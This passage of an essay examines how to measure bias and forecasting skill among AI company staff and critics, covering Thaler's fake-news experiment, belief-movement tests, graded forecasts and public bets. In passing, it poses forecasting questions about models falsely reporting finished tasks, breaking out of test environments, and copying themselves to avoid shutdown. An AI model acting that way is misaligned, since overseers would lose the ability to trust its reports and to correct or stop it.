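One remedy is to give people information for which the correct response is known. In *Bayesian or biased?*, the same three researchers compared people's political beliefs after seeing new evidence with the beliefs an unbiased Bayesian would hold. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian's beliefs, and the researchers found little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse. This counts against the popular idea that clever people are especially good at deceiving themselves,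 although Ditto and colleagues cite a number of studies that support it.

### Thaler's test: messages that contain no information

An observer can avoid arguing over the correct response if the evidence is worthless by design, because then the correct response is not to move at all. The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, built an experiment around this idea. It has three steps:

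1. A participant answers a factual question with a number, choosing a figure that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. This is the median of her beliefs. One question was about the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency.
2. She receives a message saying that the answer is greater than her guess, or that it is less. The message comes at random from True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong.
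3. She states the probability that the message came from True News, and her chance of a bonus depends on her accuracy.

The message gives her no information about whether it came from True News or Fake News. She thinks the answer has a 50% chance of being greater than her guess, so True News would say "greater" with a probability of 50%. So would Fake News, which says it whenever the answer is less. The likelihood ratio is 1, whatever her guess was. A Republican who guessed that murders rose and a Democrat who guessed that they fell should each trust both messages equally. So should people who cling to their priors or underreact to all evidence, which rules out both tendencies as alternative explanations for unequal trust.

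In 2018 Thaler ran the experiment online with 987 Americans who passed attention checks. They thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A second experiment a year later gave similar results.

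People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political questions, but not on neutral topics. A false message always pushes a person further from the correct answer, so Thaler infers that the original guesses on the political questions were off in the direction people preferred.

Thaler considered several other explanations. Participants might have misunderstood what a median is, but the results were much the same for those whose stated ranges were symmetrical around their guess. If they had wanted to make a political statement, they would have done so in their first guess, but many changed their guess afterwards to follow the messages that suited their party. He couldn't fully rule out that people thought harder when they saw a question again and that this favoured their party, though they spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones.

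Running this test on the AI dispute would require questions with recorded answers that neither group knows. An experimenter might ask how often a certain model produced a false report of having finished a difficult task. Company staff would presumably prefer a low figure, and alarmed critics a high one. Suppose staff give reassuring messages a 57% chance of being true and alarming messages 51%, while critics give reassuring messages 48% and alarming messages 59%. The gap is 6 points for staff and 11 for critics, so the experimenter can conclude that the critics are more distorted on these questions without deciding whose prior was better.

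She would need many participants. If 100 people from each group answered about as many questions as Thaler's did, the standard error would be roughly 1.8 points for each group's gap and 2.5 for the difference between the two gaps, so a real difference of 5 points would be barely detectable. She would also have to state in advance which answers each group would like. That is fairly easy for questions about misbehaviour but harder for questions about capability, because a worried employee might dread a result that would also raise the value of her shares.

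The test takes each person's guess as given, so it would miss most of the distortion already in it, such as the effect of years spent reading only work they agree with or choosing projects that never turn up bad news. It can't include questions about extinction, because the answers can't be checked. Company staff might also recognise the experiment and be more careful than usual during it, although Thaler's participants didn't correct themselves as the rounds went on.

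A message that says only "greater" or "less" is also unlike anything people read at work. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) instead used realistic information and varied its order, because a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whatever order the facts arrive in. In the first experiment, participants read reasons for or against real American ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians or supporters tended to back each proposal. An endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came first, so there was no sign that it changed how participants read the reasons.

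In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue may distort people's reading more than party loyalty does. If this carries over to AI, company lobbyists and the campaigners who oppose them would be the most affected, and researchers on both sides who mostly evaluate evidence would be less affected. An experimenter could test this by giving both groups the same audit of a model, and telling half of each group which company made the model before they read the audit and the other half afterwards.

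### The belief-movement test

Another test uses only the probabilities that people state over time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. It defines uncertainty about a claim with probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the person is certain either way. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in the person's probability. For a Bayesian, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.

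The proof needs only one step of algebra. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, then

movement − reduction = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A Bayesian can't expect her next estimate to be higher or lower, on average, than her present one, because she would already have adjusted it. The average value of *p* − *q* is therefore zero at every step, and so is the average difference between movement and reduction.

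Two tosses of a fair coin provide a simple check. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero, and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and total movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed.

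Suppose a critic's probability that a company will delay its next model goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5. Each change is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so the four changes add up to a movement of 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.25 at both the beginning and the end, so the reduction is 0. She has changed her estimate four times without becoming any more certain, which looks like overreaction to every piece of news.

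However, the equality holds only on average, so a perfect reasoner can depart from it in any one stream. Suppose she received four independent clues, each correct 70% of the time. If the first two conflicted and so did the last two, Bayes' rule would move her away from 50% and back twice. This would happen to a perfect reasoner about 18% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, movement must exceed 2.69 before one stream could count against her at the usual 95% level. Each change of mind here adds 0.04, so she would need 68 of them to pass that threshold.

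With many streams of beliefs, an observer can compare the average movement with the average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People who changed their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be a fairly stable trait. On a large sports betting market, the two quantities were nearly equal once the researchers had removed very rapid price changes.

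Someone could apply the test here by collecting repeated forecasts from company staff and critics on the same yes-or-no questions, perhaps from existing expert panels, and comparing the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction in each group. The equality holds whatever evidence a person receives, so the test works even though insiders see unreleased models. That is a considerable advantage in a dispute where one side can always say the other hasn't seen everything. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the averages, which would take 1,200 changes of five percentage points. A hundred people each revising one forecast by that much every month would reach this total in a year.

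A group with an excess of movement might be overreacting to news, or it might have started with badly mistaken forecasts. An observer can calculate the excess without choosing a prior for anyone, but the equality assumes that events happen about as often as the person's own probabilities imply. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten claims a 90% probability, only one turns out to be true, and she accepts each answer as soon as she learns it. Her average movement is 0.73 and her average reduction in uncertainty is 0.09. She handled the new evidence correctly, and the excess comes from her bad starting points.

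Motivated reasoning can also pass this test. If someone goes from 50% to 75% on every question because she would like the answer to be yes, her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0625 each time. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards a preferred belief. The simplest is to average the changes, counting a move towards danger as positive, since a Bayesian's changes should average zero. It would be suspicious if company staff's estimates of danger kept falling across many unrelated questions, but questions about AI are rarely unrelated. One good result in alignment research could justify lowering a hundred forecasts at once.

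Until the outcomes are known, neither calculation can detect bias in someone who never changes her estimate. If an insider has said 2% for ten years and a critic has said 90% for just as long, neither record shows any movement, reduction in uncertainty or drift. Quite a few people on each side may have estimates of the chance of catastrophe that are this fixed.

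## What past predictions show

Many of the AI forecasts published between 2022 and 2025 have now come due. An outside observer can measure how far a forecaster missed, and in which direction, without knowing why. She can learn quite a lot this way about who misjudged the speed of progress, but much less about who is right on alignment or catastrophe. The published records also don't compare representative samples of company staff and their critics.

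### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to change one another's minds. Some were experts in these fields, and the others were superforecasters, who had done outstandingly well in earlier contests about predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

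Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
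| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on every row, but the four results aren't independent. All of them depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so a person who underestimated that would have got all four wrong. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent gives an overwhelming likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour, but the ratio is nearer 3 if the observer treats them as a single surprise.

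Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason is that the experts' worse forecasts on climate technology partly offset their better forecasts on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen, so an overall accuracy score doesn't show this difference in expectations.

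Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would presumably have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The organisers also found that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100.

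Nobody can use the tournament to claim that the best forecasters think AI is safe, or that they think it is dangerous. Knowing that someone scored well on the 38 questions does little to help an observer judge whether to trust that person's estimate of extinction risk.

Some estimates of extinction risk may still be better than others. The accuracy scores covered bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they measure general forecasting skill. The people with the best estimates of extinction risk may have understood something about AI that doesn't help with unrelated forecasts, such as the price of hydrogen. A score based only on AI questions might be related to beliefs about AI risk, but it would rest on a few questions whose answers were mostly correlated.

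The tournament could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so a measured correlation between about −0.15 and +0.15 is compatible with zero. Luck also weakens the measured correlation. If half the variation in people's scores on 38 questions is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.14. The result therefore rules out a strong link between general short-run accuracy and views on extinction, but not a weak one in either direction.

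The tournament is better evidence about specialists and generalists than about insiders and outsiders, because its experts were not a sample of AI company staff and its superforecasters were not a sample of the companies' critics. On AI, it suggests that the generalists tended more than the specialists to predict slow progress.

### A survey of mostly worried people

At the end of 2024 and the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, about how AI would develop during 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, most heard about it through the Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.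 These people have much more in common with the alarmed critics than with the sceptics.

If alarm makes people exaggerate what AI can do, this group should have overshot.

| | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
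| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents slightly underestimated progress on the benchmarks, with forecasts for the four percentage scores averaging about 7 points too low. They also forecast barely half of the companies' actual revenue. Part of that miss came from an old starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that someone who used the correct figure and assumed revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Perhaps people who worry about AI expect others to start worrying soon.

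The respondents' distrust of the companies may have made some of their forecasts worse. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many of these people expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks suspicion of under-reporting played a small part in that forecast too, but that the main mistake was underestimating how much a model could help a novice.

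Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly higher on average (0.059 against −0.014, where individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2). If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what a high score means, and here, as in the tournament, the accuracy of near-term forecasts didn't show whose long-term view was better.

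The survey also let people give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, so people were a little too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did, so they were clearly overconfident. They tended to predict too little revenue growth.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* opened a second round of forecasts. They cover all of 2026, so nobody can score them fully until the year ends.

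### Dario Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made what is probably the best-known dated forecast by a company leader in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Although the forecast has a number and a deadline, people still disagree about whether it came true.

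About seven months later, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said that was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. The share might have been close to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and throw away, but few listeners would have thought he was counting those.

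The share kept rising. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. The figure comes from Anthropic's own report, *When AI builds itself*. So Amodei was wrong about the date, apparently by at least eight months, even if we read him charitably as talking about his own company.

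If he meant all code everywhere, the forecast did worse. Google's share reached 75% in April 2026, but the share across the industry is unmeasured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, puts the figure at 65% in its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of just over 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026 on GitHub, where programmers share and review code, up from 17% in March. These figures measure different things, but none is close to 90%.

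When Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By October, Amodei's forecast of 90% was about 40 points too high, but a forecast of no change would have been more than 45 points too low. *Claim Chowder* (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisits the forecast, which the blog's writer had put in his calendar expecting to find it funny a year later. It concludes instead that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and that his remarks had mainly been too facile.

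Redwood Research estimates that someone who doubted Amodei's forecast earned slightly more than one "bit" of credit when it failed. A bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so the failure should roughly double the odds that the doubter is the better forecaster, which is a modest penalty for Amodei. Redwood worries more that he didn't clearly admit the miss, since he has an incentive to make progress look fast and his predictions look right.

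Other staff have overstated the figure as well. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", but the official figure four months later was lower. The two figures may count different kinds of code, or Cherny's own team may be unusual, and people can exaggerate casually without holding a biased belief. Still, Redwood seems sensible to trust Anthropic's precise written claims more than its leaders' offhand remarks.

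Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is still in the future. Amodei has since said that he expects the capabilities of the company's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, as Ma (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. That prediction can't be scored, because people differ in what they find scary. In the same month he said that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). His forecast about code was too fast, but he could still have underestimated AI in general, because writing code is only one part of what the models do.

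### Aschenbrenner and the authors of AI 2027

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, several of his claims looked accurate. Investment in computing had grown even faster than he projected, the computing power behind the best models had grown at about the rate he expected, and models did well on tests of graduate-level office work. His clearest error was predicting that openly available models would fall far behind while American companies kept a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The very best models were still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on his stronger claim that the gap would be large and lasting.

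His main forecast is about 2027 and is still open. How some of his smaller forecasts score also depends on when they are graded. In spring 2026, AI revenue looked far behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues. It ends with superintelligence and includes numerical predictions that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), compared the time each development took with the time the scenario allowed, and concluded that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had a model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised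 revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

The authors could choose how to calculate the headline number. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while averaging all predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They used the first, less flattering method and explained why. By August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

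Their own forecasts had moved later than the scenario and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had moved it to mid-2028 because coding had progressed faster than they expected. Then METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because AI was doing part of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up below 4%.

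The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in most of 2025, and its authors' later, more cautious forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred in 2026. These errors don't look like a steady lean towards hype. The authors now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, a fairly precise claim that their critics can check.

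### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics have a poor recent record of predicting what AI can do, especially in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the following year's advances. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

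But many others made predictions similar to Marcus's. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AI might reach human level by 2030, gave a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. Over eighteen months of forecasts, he finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

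Todd has a reason to like this conclusion, since readers accused him of believing company hype. But his dates and numbers are easy to check, and he marks down his own forecasts as well as everyone else's. An observer who has been dismissing all company forecasts as advertising should probably discount them only by about the delay he describes.

Some doubters have corrected themselves. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports that François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of general intelligence in machines, had shortened his timelines by September 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marked her 2023 forecast about a word puzzle as false and wrote that she had underestimated language models. Quite a few people on all sides have been less frank about their wrong predictions.

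The less dramatic view has done better on the economy. Most forecasters didn't expect AI to have large effects on growth or employment by now, and as of October Todd agreed that it hadn't had them. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption would also predict this, but almost everybody made the same forecast, so being right does little to distinguish them from anyone else.

The direction of past errors has depended on what people were forecasting and when. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the volume of research and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews predictions that 352 AI researchers had made six years earlier about 32 milestones, and concludes that on the whole they were "just right".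 People have only recently begun to underestimate AI, and they might not continue to do so.

### How a scorecard can mislead

Someone can make forecasters look bad without misreporting anything, just by choosing which forecasts to list. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. One success in five is what a well-calibrated person would expect after giving each of five bold claims a 20% chance. The people who made these claims rarely attached a probability, so nobody can tell how wrong they were.

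The selection is more obvious in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which lists forecasts of dramatic events that failed or are still open, going back to a 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It leaves out forecasts that came true. A reader could conclude from it that AI forecasters always expect progress too soon, while a list of things that people once declared impossible for machines would seem to prove the opposite.

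Hedged wording protects forecasters in a similar way. Amodei said AI "may" be writing essentially all code in a year. Suppose he privately gave this a 30% chance, and a colleague who used the same word gave it 80%. The colleague's forecast would be much worse, but their published statements would be identical.

Comparing a crowd with an individual is also unfair. In the 2022 tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. If a journalist compares Amodei's personal forecast with the median of 400 outsiders, the outsiders have a large advantage, however biased each of them is. Taking the median doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, which is why the crowd still missed so much of the recent progress.

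The result also depends on whom the scorer counts as an insider. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner learned about AI inside OpenAI and made their best-known forecasts after leaving. Counting them as insiders makes insiders look bold and fairly accurate, while counting them as outsiders gives the critics that credit. A scorer could settle this in advance by classifying people by their employer on the day of the forecast, but the outsiders would then include people with years of inside experience.

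### Do company staff underpredict?

Gao claims that typical company staff often underpredict both AI progress and alarming alignment failures. The records above hardly test this claim. Amodei runs his company, so he is not typical staff, and he has reasons to talk up progress in public that an ordinary researcher answering an anonymous questionnaire would not.

Gao's claim that company staff underpredict progress in capability is plausible, because almost everybody has. A LessWrong member replied to him that plenty of other people make the same mistakes as staff, which weakens his argument. If staff err by −12 points on average and comparable outsiders err by −15, Gao is right that staff underpredict, but working at a company doesn't seem to have made their forecasts worse. If the outsiders' average is −5, his case is strong, especially as staff can see models that outsiders can't.

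His impression might also come from selective memory. Suppose his colleagues guess too low on ten questions and too high on ten others. A person who worries about AI will probably remember the low guesses better. If he recalls eight of those and three of the high ones, his colleagues will seem to guess too low 73% of the time. But he has watched them for years and may have noticed a real pattern, and nobody outside has better data.

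Better data would not be very hard to collect. An independent organisation could draw a random sample of research staff at several companies, promise them anonymity, and ask how likely they think specific events are to happen by set dates. It would ask outsiders with similar technical experience the same questions, and word every question so that a higher probability means faster progress. The sample should be random because volunteers may be people who enjoy forecasting. The organisers would also have to leave out any question whose answer staff could look up at work.

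They would need questions on many different subjects as well. If the errors on *n* questions all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average error is only as reliable as it would be with this many independent questions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Forty questions whose answers have a correlation of 0.3 with each other provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Adding another hundred benchmark questions would barely help, because one unexpectedly good model could push all the answers up together. Collecting forecasts over several years, and on subjects as different as robotics, revenue and hacking, would help much more. Some of what this requires already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring forecasts.

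There is even less evidence about alignment failures, which matter more to the main dispute. The closest question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy. Respondents gave this a 65% chance, and it happened. But that rating mostly reflects what a model can do, while Gao is talking about models behaving badly when their developers didn't expect it. One could ask staff and critics to predict how often the next model will falsely report that it has finished a difficult task, or whether it will break out of a test environment within six months of release. Someone other than the company would have to measure the outcomes, since staff may know what their employer plans to publish and could do well by predicting that instead.

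## Prediction tests agreed in advance

Company staff and their critics could avoid many of the arguments about past forecasts by choosing the questions together, before anyone knows the answers. Neither side could then list only the other's failures, or explain afterwards that it had meant something else. Setting up such a test takes four steps:

1. Find a crux, which is a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side about the main dispute.
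2. Agree on the exact wording, the deadline and who will judge the outcome.
3. Have everyone write down a probability for each question, and say how each possible answer would change their view of the main dispute.
4. Score the probabilities once the judge has announced the answers.

Public bets show why the wording needs care. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, betting on fast growth pays on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20%. The bet therefore shows little more than whether each person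 puts that probability above or below 20%. Written probabilities reveal much more, since someone at 21% and someone at 90% could make the same bet.

Terms can also be precise and still miss what people were arguing about. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one party pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one. A crash requires at least two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. AI share prices could halve without any of these conditions being met. The companies' revenue has grown so much that the bet is almost settled, but that gives someone who thinks investors are overpaying for AI no reason to change their mind.

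### How many questions it takes

A question can show which side is the better forecaster only if the two sides give different probabilities. If staff and critics both say 70%, they get the same score whatever happens. This rules out many obvious questions. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short run but disagreed about the risk of extinction.

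Suppose one side gives each question a probability *p*, the other gives it *q*, and *p* is right. The evidence that each question provides, on average, is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

The expected evidence from a question is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the side that is right, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as it is here. If one side says 70%, the other says 50% and 70% is right, each question yields about 0.082 nats on average. An observer who starts with even odds needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, to reach 20 to 1, which takes about 36 independent questions.

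| Side that is right | Other side | Nats per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 65% | 0.006 | About 530 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | About 36 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | About 8 |

These are averages, and luck can easily spoil a test of 36 questions. The side that says 70% would have slightly less than an even chance of reaching 20 to 1, and about a 9% chance of ending up behind. The organisers would need about 95 questions to give it a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1. That agrees well with Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which says it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from those who made a few lucky guesses.

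The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.03, then by the formula given earlier for the effective number of questions, even an unlimited number of questions is worth only about 33 independent ones.

### The olympiad bet

The best-known bet between two people who disagree about AI risk was on a single question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both prominent safety researchers, had argued in 2021 about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the chance each gave to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests.

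Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each outcome would give the forecaster it favoured. A gold medal was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on his own, so it would give Yudkowsky one bit. Failure to win gold was only about 1.1 times (92/84) as probable on Christiano's forecast as on Yudkowsky's, so it would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

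The bet could have been hard to judge. Yudkowsky had based his forecast on an existing challenge whose rules required the winning AI to be open source. He noticed this at the time and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist. When OpenAI announced its result, two readers still disagreed about whether it met the terms of the bet yet.

Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he called the bet "mostly just a brute test" of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions closer to their main disagreement but could not agree on any. One reader thought even doubling Yudkowsky's credit was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the forecast, and Christiano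 accepted that not updating much would be reasonable.

Yudkowsky's win is also weak evidence for his theory in particular, because a commenter who took his side of the bet did so for different reasons and believed most people in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the olympiad normally has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which was exceptionally hard and which the AI systems failed to solve. Christiano had said a gold medal won without solving the hardest problems would change his mind somewhat less. By the time the bet was over, one reader had lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

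### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more systematic search for cruxes in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited eleven people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were worried about it, mostly AI safety researchers. Neither group represents company staff. The sceptics also differ from people who think companies exaggerate what AI can do, because their median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

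For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each summarised the other's view and the two looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and the organisers then chose four for about an hour's work each. Nearly all the questions were about events by 2030. Participants estimated how probable each event was and how probable they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

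The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six cited government and public responses to AI that spring rather than their opponents' arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their views moved so little. Such small shifts are fairly typical of adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

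The best crux was whether METR, the evaluation group, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

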